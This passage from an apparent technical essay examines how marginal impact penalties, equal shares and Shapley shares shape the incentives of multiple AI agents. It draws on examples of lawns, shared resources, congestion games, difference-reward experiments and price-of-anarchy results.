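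A more important difference is that the students paid no impact penalty. Each considered their own loss of €15, whereas a marginal impact penalty would have charged them for the losses of all ten. In the 140–160 games, an extra chip was worth €0.75 to its buyer but €7.50 to the group. Those groups failed when people bore only their own share of the risk, so their failure is not evidence that marginal penalties would fail too.

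Experiments in which people take from a shared resource more closely resemble the harm that penalties are meant to control. Maas, Goemans and colleagues (2017) found in *Dilemmas, coordination and defection* that an uncertain tipping point made people more likely to destroy the resource, and that taxes and fines reduced consumption and prevented its destruction. The result for taxes and fines is encouraging for charges in general, but a tax need not equal each person's marginal harm.

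In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four language model agents played an extraction game with a pool of $120 that collapsed if it fell to $12. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full, but it collapsed earlier and more often when some had more power than others. A penalty based only on the number of agents and the size of the pool would not account for this difference.

### Damage that remains when activity falls

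The bridge stays collapsed after the robots leave because its damage depends on the heaviest load it has ever carried. In the curves in earlier sections, damage depends only on the current level of activity. Barrett and Dannenberg give the examples of debris that makes an orbit unusable and antibiotic use that makes a disease drug-resistant. A bank that fails during a run also does not reopen just because its customers stop withdrawing money.

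Other systems recover, but only after activity falls well below the level that caused the damage. A shallow lake polluted by fertiliser can stay murky even after pollution falls back to a level at which the water was once clear. Suppose a lake turns murky when 100 farms drain into it and clears only when fewer than 60 do. With 80 farms, the lake may be clear or murky, depending on whether there were ever 100. If it is murky, removing any one farm changes nothing, so each farm's marginal harm from then on is zero, even though removing 21 together would clear the water.

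This undermines the removal trials described earlier, which compare removing agents one at a time with removing them all. Removing agents after the bridge has fallen doesn't restore it, so both kinds of trial measure no harm. An operator would have to run the trials before the collapse or in a simulation that starts before it.

A penalty's time horizon also matters. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a language model shared a simulated energy reserve that refilled fastest at an intermediate level. Each agent had instructions to protect its own electricity supply, and the agents could not communicate. They preserved the reserve when their demand was no higher than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, the reserve fell below the intermediate level within five to seven rounds. It then refilled more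 slowly as it emptied, and lost storage capacity. A penalty that covered only the next round would miss most of the harm from the early withdrawals, because the shortages came later.

The extraction game that Willis and colleagues used is harsher. If every player takes the larger amount from a full stock in the same round, nothing is left to regrow. Nobody can do further harm after that round, so a stepwise marginal penalty is zero for the rest of the game.

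## Whether a miscount makes agents too cautious or not cautious enough

When exactly 100 robots bring down the footbridge, their penalties total £100 million for £1 million of damage. But each robot's caution depends on how much it would reduce its own penalty by holding back, and that amount can be right even when the total is badly wrong. So a total that exceeds the harm doesn't necessarily make robots too cautious, nor does a total below the harm necessarily make them careless.

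### Private gain and social gain

The social value of what the agents do is their combined benefit minus the harm:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ − D(X)

An agent with a marginal impact penalty and a weight μ of 1 maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ − D(X) + D(X − xᵢ)

X − xᵢ is the activity of all the other agents. As long as they carry on as before, agent i cannot change it, so the last term is constant for that agent. If the agent changes its own activity, only uᵢ and D(X) change, and each changes by the same amount in both formulas, so whenever Uᵢ rises by £1, W does too.

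The best joint outcome is therefore always an equilibrium. When W is at its maximum, no agent can raise it by changing its own behaviour, so no agent can raise its own Uᵢ either. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of D, so it holds for convex, concave, S-shaped and threshold damage.

Whether agents are too cautious or not cautious enough also depends on how the designer measures benefit and harm. Both have to be in the same units, and the agent's task score has to match what the task is worth to people. If one agent's activity lowers another's benefit, as in a queue, the designer has to count that loss as part of the harm.

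Economists developed the idea long before anyone applied it to AI. Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, credits it to Arthur Pigou and William Baumol. A government taxes each unit of pollution at the cost one more unit would impose on its victims, so polluters take that cost into account when deciding how much to produce.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, used the same principle at NASA to train groups of programs that learn by trial and error. They reward each program with the whole system's score minus the score it would have had with that program's contribution set to zero. They call this reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. Later researchers usually call it the difference reward. It equals Uᵢ exactly if the system's score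 is W and an agent that does nothing earns nothing.

Wolpert and Tumer call a system "factored" if an agent raises its own reward exactly when it raises the system's score. They prove that this happens only if each agent's reward rises with the system's score and otherwise depends on nothing the agent can affect. That is why the robots on the firm lawn had the same incentive to stay off the grass under both baselines, even though the bills for £100 of damage came to £1,000 under one and £190 under the other.

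Penalties that add up to the total harm can still give agents the wrong incentives. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, point out that when agents' rewards sum to the system's score, agents pursuing those rewards can end up making the score as low as possible. In rush-hour traffic, for example, the total time lost is the sum of the drivers' own delays, but drivers who each minimise their own delay can still jam the road.

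The proof also fails if an agent can influence its own baseline. Suppose one robot crosses the waterlogged lawn and nine others follow its lead. If the designer calculates the first robot's penalty with the other nine crossings left in place, that penalty is £1, although the robot's decision led to £100 of damage. Wolpert and Tumer propose switching off everything in the baseline that the agent's choice affects, including any followers. In one of their tests, some agents had to go wherever their leaders went. They designed it to show that a poor guess about who affects whom leads to poor results.

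### An overcount that gives the right restraint

Suppose many small agents do work worth £12 per unit of activity, and their total activity X causes damage D = X². The net benefit, 12X − X², is highest at six units, where £72 of benefit minus £36 of harm leaves £36.

One more unit of activity does about 2X of damage, so a marginal penalty charges that amount for it. Agents add activity until 2X reaches £12, which happens at six units. They then pay £72 in total for £36 of harm. The charges overcount the harm by a factor of two, but the level of activity is exactly right.

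Charging each unit an average share of the harm would make it cost X, so the charges would total X², the same as the harm. But agents would keep adding activity until X reached 12, where £144 of benefit would be matched by £144 of harm, leaving no net benefit. An agent that adds a unit pays only X, while the damage rises by 2X. The other agents pay the rest because their shares go up.

| Charge per unit | Activity | Total charges | Harm | Net benefit |
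|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal harm, 2X | 6 | £72 | £36 | £36 |
| Average share, X | 12 | £144 | £144 | £0 |
| Twice the marginal harm, 4X | 3 | £36 | £9 | £27 |

An operator could cause the same failure by trying to correct the overcount. On this curve, the average share is half the marginal harm, so the charges add up to twice the harm. If the operator halved them to match the harm, activity would double and the net benefit would fall to zero. Doubling the charges would be a smaller mistake here, since it would lose only a quarter of the net benefit.

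The result does not require many agents. If ten equal agents do the work, marginal penalties still stop them at a total of six units and collect £68.40. Average shares let them reach 10.9 units, for a net benefit of £11.90. The net benefit is above zero because each agent now bears a noticeable part of the rise in the average, but it is only a third of what they could have achieved.

### Two equilibria when damage saturates

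The best outcome is always an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. Suppose ten agents can each gain £1 by acting, and a harm of £50 occurs if any of them acts.

| Agents acting | Total benefit minus harm | Penalty for each acting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | – |
| 1 | −£49 | £50 |
| 2 | −£48 | £0 |
| 9 | −£41 | £0 |
| 10 | −£40 | £0 |

If no agent is acting, the first to start would gain £1 and pay a £50 penalty, so none starts. If all ten are acting, an agent that stopped would lose £1 and prevent no damage, so every penalty is zero and none stops. Both situations are equilibria, but in the second the group is £40 worse off than if no agent had acted.

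Private and social gain still align, because once the harm has occurred, each extra agent that acts makes the group £1 better off. But these small improvements leave the group at −£40, and it can reach zero only if all ten agents stop together.

One mistake can be enough to get all ten agents acting. Suppose no agent is acting until one does so by accident, and the ten then reconsider one at a time in random order. If the agent that made the mistake goes first, which happens one time in ten, it faces a £50 penalty and stops. The other nine times, a different agent goes first and joins in without penalty. Neither then has any reason to stop, so the other eight join in and all ten keep acting indefinitely.

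Expectations can have the same effect. An agent will act if it thinks each of the others has more than about a 35 per cent chance of acting, because it thinks the harm will probably happen anyway.

A group can also get stuck at the cautious equilibrium when acting would be better. If the harm were £5 instead of £50, all ten agents acting would produce a net benefit of £5. But the first to act would have to pay £5 to gain £1, so none would start. Marginal penalties undercount the harm when damage saturates, but they can make agents either too careless or too cautious, depending on where the group starts.

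Economists have known about this problem since the 1970s. Murty reports that Baumol and David Bradford showed in 1972 that if a harm is severe enough, an economy may not have the single peak that economists usually assume. It can then have several local optima, outcomes that no small change would improve, even if a better one exists elsewhere. Pigou's taxes can support any efficient outcome as an equilibrium, but they can also support inefficient ones. In the ten-agent example, the two local optima are worth £0 and −£40.

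Murty also describes an argument David Starrett made the same year for why this might be common. A firm harmed by pollution can always shut down, so it cannot lose more than its entire output. Once it has closed, further pollution does it no more harm. Any damage with a limited number of victims, each with a limited amount to lose, must eventually level off.

Other economists objected that land, air and water can absorb only a limited amount of waste, and that the problem disappears if people trade rights to this capacity. Murty replies that the problem remains for pollution itself, since firms can always produce more of it. The paper's solution adds information about quantities to the prices and lets those affected decide together how much pollution to accept.

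Agents that learn from experience can avoid some bad equilibria but may stay in others. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that certain very inefficient equilibria in congestion problems are unstable, so learning agents almost never settle there. But it also notes that an equilibrium normally attracts nearby learners if it is strict, meaning that any agent that changed its behaviour alone would be worse off. The equilibrium in which all ten agents act is strict, because each would lose £1 by stopping, so learning would tend to keep them there.

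### When the harm needs every agent

Suppose the ten agents still gain £1 each by acting, but a harm of £5 occurs only if all ten act. If they all act, the net benefit is £5. Removing any one of them would prevent the harm, so each pays a £5 penalty, and the penalties total £50, ten times the harm.

If the agents take turns to reconsider, this overcount does not make the outcome worse. The first agent to reconsider gives up £1 to avoid a £5 penalty. The harm then no longer occurs, so the other nine face no penalty and keep acting. The agent that stopped does not start again, because it would incur the £5 penalty. Nine agents acting is the best possible outcome, with a net benefit of £9.

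If all ten instead react at the same moment, each sees a £5 penalty, so they all stop. In the next round, each sees that acting alone would cost it nothing, so they all start again. The net benefit alternates between £5 and £0, averaging £2.50.

The agents could avoid this cycle by choosing at random. Suppose each acts with probability p. An agent that acts gains £1 and, if the other nine all act as well, pays £5. It is indifferent between acting and not acting when

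1 = 5p⁹

which gives p = 0.836. The expected net benefit is then 10p − 5p¹⁰, or about £7.50, compared with £9 when exactly nine act. All ten act in about 17 per cent of rounds, exactly nine act in 33 per cent, and eight or fewer act in the remaining half. The agents are therefore too cautious about half the time and not cautious enough about a sixth of the time.

Changing the size of the penalty wouldn't recover the missing £1.50. If all ten agents must use the same probability, 0.836 gives the highest expected net benefit. They fall short of £9 because they have no way to agree which of them should stay out.

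Piliouras and colleagues find the same kind of overreaction in much larger groups. They study congestion among so many users that each has a negligible effect, a case researchers had long considered very stable. Standard learning methods settle if agents adjust in small enough steps. But if agents respond strongly to the delays they experience, their choices can swing back and forth or become chaotic. In some symmetric networks, the average delay is then 2ᵖ times the lowest possible average, where p here is the power in the formula for delay.

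A factor like this can arise with two identical roads. Delay is lowest when half the traffic takes each road. If every driver instead takes the road that was empty yesterday, that road carries twice as much traffic as it would under an even split. When delay rises as the fourth power of traffic, this makes every driver's delay 16 times as long.

The agents in that study responded to their own delays and faced no marginal penalties. Such penalties could make the swings worse. On a road with a fourth-power curve, the marginal delay is five times a driver's own delay, so an agent that learned at the same rate would react to a signal five times as strong. A designer could counter this by making each agent adjust more slowly or by letting only a few reconsider at a time.

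### Weights, prices and limits

Marginal penalties can also restrain agents too much if the designer sets the weight μ by testing a single agent. Suppose one robot crosses the firm lawn alone and does £1 of damage. The designer wants it to treat a crossing as costing £10, its average share of the damage in a group of ten, so sets μ to 10.

If each crossing saves £25 of time, all ten robots should cross, since even the tenth crossing adds only £19 of damage. The net benefit would be £150. But with μ at 10, the first robot to cross pays £10 and the second would pay £30, which is more than the £25 it would save. Only one robot crosses, and the net benefit is £24.

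Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure of lowering μ until the agent does something useful would give the same result. A robot tested alone would start to cross when μ fell just below 25. At that weight, a second robot would face a penalty of almost £75, so only one would cross.

On the waterlogged lawn, the same test leads to the opposite mistake. A robot crossing alone does £40 of damage, so the designer sets μ to a quarter to reduce its penalty to £10. When all ten cross, each robot's penalty is 25p, and the penalties total £2.50 for £100 of damage.

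A price per unit of activity, like Pigou's tax, charges every unit at the rate for the last one. This nearly matches the marginal harm of a small agent, but it overcharges a large agent when the damage curve is convex, because most of that agent's activity did less damage than its last unit.

Suppose a single agent does all the work in the example where activity is worth £12 per unit and D = X². Removing the agent would remove all the damage, so its exact marginal harm is X², and with that penalty it stops at the ideal six units. A price of 2X per unit would instead cost it 2X² in total. Knowing that its own activity raises the price, the agent would stop at three units, and the net benefit would be £27 instead of £36. At the same price, two equal agents would do four units in total, with a net benefit of £32, and ten would do 5.5 units, with a net benefit of £35.70. The error almost disappears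 as the agents become smaller. On a concave curve the error is reversed, so a large agent pays too little.

Some designers may prefer a fixed limit, which forbids any action whose marginal harm exceeds a certain amount, regardless of what the action is worth. With a limit of £10 on the firm lawn, five robots can cross, because the fifth adds £9 of damage and the sixth would add £11. If each crossing is worth £25, the limit is too strict, and the net benefit is £100 instead of £150. If each crossing is worth £4, the limit is too loose, because five crossings produce £20 of benefit and £25 of damage, while stopping at two would give a net benefit of £4.

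Limits on marginal harm also fail to prevent harms that have already saturated. In the example with the £50 harm, a limit of £1 would stop the first agent from acting. But if all ten were already acting, each agent's marginal harm would be zero, so they would all comply with the limit.

### Experiments with difference rewards

Most of the experimental evidence comes from congestion problems, where researchers have compared difference rewards with other ways of rewarding agents. Wolpert and Tumer had 168 simulated agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar each week. A night was worth most with six visitors and lost value as more arrived. The agents knew only their own rewards from earlier weeks.

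In one group, each agent received an equal share of the value of the night it attended. In a second group, each agent received the value of the whole week. Agents in a third group received difference rewards. The results are averages over 50 runs.

Difference rewards and whole-week rewards both led to the best possible outcome, but whole-week rewards took much longer. When only one of the seven nights had any value, they took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as difference rewards. When all seven nights had value, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. Whole-week rewards make it hard for an agent to learn the effect of its own choice, because 167 other choices also affect its reward.

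Equal shares added up exactly to the total value, but the results were poor and got worse as the agents learned. An agent that joined a crowded night still received a positive share, even though its arrival lowered the night's value for the others. Average shares allow too much activity in the D = X² example for the same reason.

The best arrangement for seven nights put six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. The crowded night was already almost worthless, so an extra visitor did almost no further damage. Here, the low marginal harm of using a saturated resource led agents to this arrangement.

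Wolpert and Tumer compared data-network routers that learned from difference rewards with routers that sent each packet by the lowest-cost path for that packet. Average costs were as much as 32 per cent higher with the lowest-cost-path method. The difference was especially clear when they added a link to a network. In one case, the new link raised the average cost per packet from 6.35 to 8.35 under the lowest-cost-path method because too many routers used it. With difference rewards, the cost fell to 5.93.

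In these comparisons, however, a version of the program with full knowledge of the traffic made some of the learning routers' decisions. Without that help, the routers did worse than the shortest-path method on the largest network. The experiment is good evidence that the difference reward gives agents the right incentive, but weaker evidence that simple learners can learn to act on it without help.

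Later researchers disagreed about how well difference rewards work. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) describes a test in which 100 agents spread themselves over six sections of a beach. Each section was best with six visitors, and the highest possible total score was 11.04. Agents with difference rewards never reached that score with five moves in which to settle, and reached it only with 15 or more. A new method, which increased the penalty for crowding by treating several sections as one, did better, and it also did better in a test with 1,000 agents.

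*Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) repeated the test with 100 agents and five moves, and found that difference rewards were among the best methods. It also pointed out an error in the earlier paper's formula for the difference reward. When the formula removed an agent from the beach, it reduced the crowding but still counted that agent as a visitor.

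The incorrect formula gives every agent a negative reward, which is lowest when a section has exactly six visitors. If Malialis and colleagues used it in their experiments, it drove agents away from the best arrangement. They printed the correct formula in a later version of their paper but did not say whether they reran the experiments.

Rădulescu and colleagues then tried a harder problem, in which 50 agents chose among three routes that shared some stretches of road. Difference rewards reached the highest possible score of 5.22. The method from the 2016 paper did not reach it with any grouping they tested, because filling one route also added traffic to the others.

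Difference rewards also worked when some agents ignored them. Malialis and colleagues simulated 500 cars choosing among nine lanes, and performance fell only slightly when a quarter of the drivers refused to change lanes.

In the bar, beach and road problems, the designers knew the exact formula for each resource's value, so they could calculate every agent's marginal effect without error. Designers of real systems would usually have to estimate it. In the robot experiments described earlier, a difference reward did barely better than ignoring side effects, which suggests that the benefit can disappear when the comparison is less exact.

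### Whether anyone should add up marginal harms

People who judge decisions by their marginal effects can answer complaints about overcounting by saying that nobody should add these effects together. Each figure describes the removal of one cause while the others remain, as with the attributable fractions for smoking and asbestos. When ten agents jointly cause £5 of harm, stopping any one of them would prevent £5, and so would stopping all ten. Adding the ten effects gives £50, but no change would prevent that much harm.

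This reply is right for an agent deciding what to do, and dividing the harm so that the penalties add up to the correct total can lead to a worse decision. If each of the ten agents paid an equal share of the £5, acting would cost 50p and bring in £1, so all ten would act, for a net benefit of £5. With marginal penalties and turn-taking, one agent stays out and the net benefit is £9.

The reply is less helpful when damage saturates. In the example with the £50 harm, none of the ten agents would prevent any damage by stopping alone. A designer who examined them one at a time would find no reason to change anything, even though the group is losing £40. The designer would see the loss only by comparing this outcome with one where all ten stop.

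## Marginal charges compared with shares that add up to the total

When a harm saturates, every agent's marginal penalty can be zero even though the group does serious damage. One remedy is to divide the whole harm among the agents, so that at least one of them is always penalized. RECON, the blame algorithm for robot teams, does this by scaling the robots' blame values to add up to the joint penalty. Economists and control engineers have studied two simpler methods, equal shares and Shapley shares.

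### Equal and Shapley shares

Suppose agent A deletes a company's backups, and agents B and C each overwrite its database. Losing the data costs the company £60. If the backups had survived, restoring the database would have cost £6, whether one agent overwrote it or both did. Deleting the backups does no harm if the database is intact.

Under equal shares, each agent pays £20. An agent's Shapley share is its average bill over the six orders in which the three could have acted. In the order A, B, C, the data is lost when B acts, so B pays £60. In the order B, A, C, B pays £6 and A pays the other £54.

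| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal harm | £54 | £0 | £0 | £54 |
| Equal share | £20 | £20 | £20 | £60 |
| Shapley share | £36 | £12 | £12 | £60 |

B and C have no marginal harm because either of them was enough to ruin the database. Their Shapley shares are above zero, but lower than A's, because the data could not have been lost without A.

For identical agents, equal and Shapley shares are the same. For agents that do different things, equal shares are easier to calculate but can leave the group without any equilibrium, so some agent always wants to change its choice. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman prove in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) that if a rule's shares always sum to the total and it guarantees an equilibrium in every game of this kind, it must be a form of Shapley share, possibly with some agents weighted more than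 others. However, Shapley shares for 20 different agents can require an estimate of harm for every subset of them, which is more than a million estimates, while one agent's marginal harm requires only two.

### Why exact totals and exact incentives conflict

For a charge to match every change in harm that an agent causes, it must be the total harm minus a term the agent cannot affect:

D(X) − hᵢ

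If an agent that does nothing pays nothing, hᵢ has to equal D(X − xᵢ), so the only possible charge is the agent's marginal harm. Marginal harms add up to the total for every set of agents only when damage is linear, so when damage is nonlinear, no rule of this kind can always get both the total and the incentives right.

An operator can sometimes keep the incentive of marginal charges and make the bills add up to the total damage by paying agents that cause no damage. On the firm lawn, where D = X², the ten robots' marginal charges come to £190 for £100 of damage. Suppose the operator refunds each robot 25p for every pair of other robots that cross. When all ten cross, there are 36 such pairs, so each robot gets £9 back and pays £10 overall, and the bills sum to £100. A robot that goes round pays no charge and collects £9, which leaves it £19 better off than if it had crossed, the same difference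 as without the refund. The bills of all ten robots then sum to £81, which is the damage from nine crossings.

This works because squared damage comes only from individual robots and pairs of robots, and every pair leaves eight others to receive a refund. It fails when a harm occurs only if all ten robots act, because no robot is left to receive a refund. The refund also gives an owner a reason to register extra, unused robots.

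The economist Bengt Holmström published the best-known version of the conflict in 1982, in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. In his model, each member of a team chooses how hard to work. Effort is a burden to the member, nobody else can observe it, and output rises smoothly with everyone's effort. The members divide the output by a rule that depends only on the total, and their shares always add up to that total. Holmström proved that no such rule makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

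In the simplest case, where shares rise smoothly with output, a member will work efficiently only if it receives the full £1 from each extra £1 it produces. In a team of ten, total pay would then have to rise by £10 whenever output rose by £1, but there is only £1 more to divide. Likewise, each of ten agents would have to pay £1 for every extra £1 of harm, so their total charges would rise ten times as fast as the harm.

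Holmström's conflict arises even when output is the sum of everyone's effort, because the rule cannot depend on who did what. An operator who logs each robot's crossings can charge for them directly, which removes the conflict when damage is linear. Holmström instead resolved it by bringing in an outsider who can keep or cover the difference between the payments and the output.

A penalty inside an AI agent's objective needs no such outsider, because it is only a number that the agent tries to keep low. The total matters when an operator charges the agents' owners real money. *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (Eriksen and Kazempour, 2026) studies a similar case in the Danish electricity market. A company buys power for a group of consumers and pays a penalty if their combined use misses the forecast in the direction that worsens the national imbalance. The company must then divide that penalty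 among the consumers.

Suppose the penalty is £10 for each megawatt-hour the group is short. One consumer uses 5 more than forecast and another uses 4 less, so the group is 1 short and the company owes a £10 penalty. Without the first consumer there would be no penalty, so that consumer's marginal charge is £10. Without the second, the penalty would be £50, so that consumer should receive £40. The company would collect £10 and pay out £40, losing £30 on top of the £10 penalty. Eriksen and Kazempour prove that whenever marginal charges in this market don't add up to the total penalty, they add up to less, and the company has to cover the difference.

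Charging every consumer the same rate per unit avoids the shortfall but can overcharge some of them. In 2024 data for 19 Danish consumers, forming a group cut the total penalty by 10 per cent, but a flat rate made some consumers pay more than twice what they would have paid alone. Under Shapley shares, which account for how well each consumer's errors offset the others', no group of consumers could have saved money by leaving.

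### How shares change what agents do

When k identical agents act, each agent's equal share is D(k)/k. We can add up these shares as the agents join one at a time:

Φ(X) = D(1)/1 + D(2)/2 + … + D(X)/X

The last agent to join pays Φ(X) − Φ(X − 1), which would be its marginal harm if the damage curve were Φ instead of D. Agents that pay equal shares of D therefore make the same choices as agents that pay marginal charges on Φ. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that every Shapley rule is equivalent in this way to a marginal rule on some other function.

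The table compares the two curves for ten robots that do £100 of damage.

| Damage curve | Marginal harm of each robot | Equal share | Φ(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | £19 | £10 | £55 |
| Straight line | £10 | £10 | £100 |
| Square root | £5.10 | £10 | £159 |
| £100 if any robot crosses | £0 | £10 | £293 |

On the squared curve, robots that pay shares act as though ten crossings did only £55 of damage. That is why, in the earlier example, average charges let activity reach 12 units instead of 6.

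On the concave curves, shares exceed marginal harm, which helps when the group is stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the earlier example, marginal penalties gave ten agents no reason to stop causing a £50 harm, although each gained only £1 from acting. With equal shares, each pays £5 to gain £1, so the first to reconsider stops. This raises the shares of the remaining agents, who then stop too.

But the same charges can deter useful work. Suppose one agent gains £60 from acting and nine others gain £4 each, with the same £50 harm. The best outcome is for all ten to act, for a net benefit of £46, because the first agent's gain exceeds the harm and the others add no further harm. Equal shares would charge each of the ten £5, which is more than the nine would gain, so they stay out and the net benefit falls to £10. With marginal charges, the first agent acts despite a £50 penalty, and the others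 join for free.

### Worst cases when each agent is large

Researchers have also compared these rules in congestion games, where each user must travel by a route made up of one or more roads, and the delay on a road depends only on how many users take it. They measure each rule by its price of anarchy, which is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total delay. Tolls affect users' choices but don't count towards this total.

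As in a queue, each user's own delay is an equal share of the total delay. A marginal toll adds the difference between that share and the marginal harm the user causes. Comparing no toll with a marginal toll therefore compares equal shares with marginal charges.

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) calculates the price of anarchy for the worst possible network and finds the best local toll, meaning one that depends only on a road's own delay formula and number of users.

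| Delay on each road rises with | No toll | Marginal toll | Best local toll | Best local toll that ignores traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.012 | 2.15 |
| Square of that number | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.101 | 5.33 |
| Cube of that number | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.551 | 18.36 |

In each row, the guarantee is worse with marginal tolls than with no tolls. The best outcome is still an equilibrium under marginal tolls, but the price of anarchy measures the worst equilibrium. Marginal tolls can create bad equilibria.

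Paccagnan and colleagues demonstrate this with two drivers and roads on which the delay equals the number of drivers. Each driver can take a direct road to the destination or a detour of three roads, the last of which is the other driver's direct road. In the worst equilibrium, the total delay is 2 without tolls and 6 with marginal tolls.

If both go direct, each has a delay of 1. If both take their detours, each of the six roads has one driver on it, so each driver has a delay of 3. Without tolls, a driver who switched to the direct road would share it with the other and have a delay of only 2, so both would leave their detours. A marginal toll adds 1 for the delay the switching driver causes the other. The delay plus toll on the direct road is then also 3, so neither driver has a reason to switch, and both can remain on their detours with three times the delay they would have if both went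 direct.

The example depends on a tie, but changing the detour time from 3 to 2.9 removes it. Each driver would then be strictly worse off switching alone, and the total delay would still be 2.9 times the minimum. Like the ten agents stuck in a saturated harm, the drivers can reach the better outcome only by switching together.

The marginal toll discourages a driver from crowding a road that the other driver should not be using. The best local tolls avoid this problem. For linear delay, Paccagnan and colleagues' formula gives a toll of about 1.0 for one or two drivers on a road, 1.1 for three and 1.2 for four, while the marginal toll rises from 0 for one driver to 3 for four. The best toll is almost a flat fee for each road, so it mainly discourages long routes. In the two-driver example, it would raise the cost of the detour to about 6 and the cost of sharing the direct road to about 3,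 so both drivers would go direct.

*Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) reports results for 20 agents that share resources. When the total cost of a resource is the square of its number of users, the price of anarchy is 1.24 times the best rule's under Shapley shares and 1.49 times under marginal charges. These are the same results in another form, so they should not count as independent evidence. Linear delay per user gives a squared total, and dividing 2.50 and 3.00 by 2.012 gives the same two figures.

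The study also gives results for gentler curves. When the total cost is linear, the rules coincide and the gap disappears. When the cost rises with the number of users to the power 1.5, Shapley shares are 9 per cent worse than the best rule and marginal charges are 33 per cent worse. At a power of 1.2, the best rule charges each of two users 48.4 per cent of the resource's cost, compared with 50 per cent for Shapley shares and 56.4 per cent for marginal charges. To protect against the worst case, a designer would therefore charge slightly less for crowding than Shapley shares do, and much less than the marginal harm.

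### What changes when agents are small

These results depend on each user being a large part of the traffic. Suppose we replace each of the two drivers with two drivers half the size, so that four small cars cause the same delay as the two large ones did. If all four take their detours, each driver's delay and marginal toll add up to 4.5. A driver who switched to the direct road would reduce that sum to 2.5, so the bad equilibrium disappears. Small drivers add less to the traffic on the road they join, and on the detour they now pay a toll for delaying the other driver who started from the same place.

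When users are infinitely small, marginal tolls always minimize total delay. Paccagnan and colleagues also cite a proof that on any fixed network, marginal tolls become optimal as the number of users grows. Their own figures do not improve with more users because they let the network grow too, so each road in the worst case still has only a few users. For an operator, the size of the fleet therefore matters less than the number of agents that share each resource. A thousand agents spread over a thousand small databases can behave more like the two drivers than like a crowd.

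Even for large users, real networks may be far from the worst case. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) considers roads whose travel time has a fixed part and a part that rises linearly with traffic. If, on every road, the congestion a lone driver causes makes up at most 5 per cent of that driver's travel time, the best taxes guarantee a total travel time within 5 per cent of the minimum. In standard models of city roads, the fixed part is much larger than the congestion from one driver, so the guaranteed total is close to the minimum.

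Without a fixed part, the best taxes guarantee a factor of 2 for linear delay and 5 for quadratic delay. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor, even if it chooses every driver's route. Some of the inefficiency in the table therefore comes from the difficulty of finding the best routes, which a planner with full control would also face. The local tolls come very close to these limits using only information about each road.

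These ratios don't apply directly to the lawn, where a robot can stay off the grass and each crossing has a benefit. In the average-charge example, the best possible net benefit was £36 but the equilibrium gave £0, so no finite ratio can describe the loss. The congestion results are more relevant to agents that must finish a job and can choose only which server or route to use.

### Worst cases when harm saturates

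The congestion results cover convex harm. *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally* (Klimm and Schmand, 2018) covers harm that levels off. It studies rules whose shares always sum to the total, again with agents that must choose among options. With n agents under Shapley shares, total harm in the worst equilibrium can be up to n times the minimum. None of these rules has a better worst case if it must guarantee an equilibrium and use only information about each resource and its users.

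Suppose ten agents all use a machine that causes £100 of pollution, however many jobs it runs. A cleaner machine would cause £10. Each agent pays a £10 share on the dirty machine and would also pay £10 if it moved to the clean one alone, so none has a reason to move. If all ten moved, the pollution would fall from £100 to £10.

Marginal charges can do far worse. Removing any one of the ten agents would not reduce the dirty machine's pollution, so each agent pays nothing. They would all keep using the machine even if it caused £1 million of pollution. When harm is saturated, there is no limit to how bad the worst equilibrium under marginal charges can be.

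The comparison reverses for the best equilibrium. Suppose the ten agents can share a machine that causes £101 of pollution or each use their own. The first agent's machine causes £100, the second's £50, the third's £33.33, and so on down to £10 for the tenth. Sharing is best for the group, but the tenth agent's equal share would be £10.10, so it switches to its own machine and pays £10. The other nine would then pay £11.22 each, so the ninth switches and pays £11.11. This continues until every agent uses its own machine and the pollution totals £293. With marginal charges, agents that already share the machine pay nothing and stay.

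A loss of this kind grows slowly with the number of agents. Klimm and Schmand show that, when costs level off, the best equilibrium for n agents under Shapley shares costs at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n times the minimum, or about 2.9 times for ten agents. When costs are convex, the best equilibrium can cost n times the minimum, and there is no limit on the cost of the worst. The figure of 2.50 in the congestion table is much lower because it covers only costs that grow no faster than the square of the number of users, while convex costs in general can grow arbitrarily fast.

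Marginal charges are therefore more attractive if an operator can start the agents in a good arrangement and keep them there. If the agents might start anywhere, shares protect better against harms that have already saturated.

Saturation is much less dangerous when agents produce benefits. Suppose several agents choose which targets to inspect, and a second inspection of the same target adds nothing. An agent rewarded for its marginal contribution gets no reward for inspecting a target that another agent has covered, so it looks for a new one. When agents are instead penalized for marginal harm, an agent incurs no penalty at a resource that others have already ruined, so it has a reason to stay there.

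Paccagnan and Marden calculate that marginal rewards guarantee at least half the best possible value in such inspection problems, while the best rule guarantees about 63 per cent. That advantage can disappear when agents can't all observe one another. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that no rule can then guarantee more than half. Marginal rewards still guarantee half if at least one agent in every pair can see what the other is doing.

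## Charging whole fleets or capping the total

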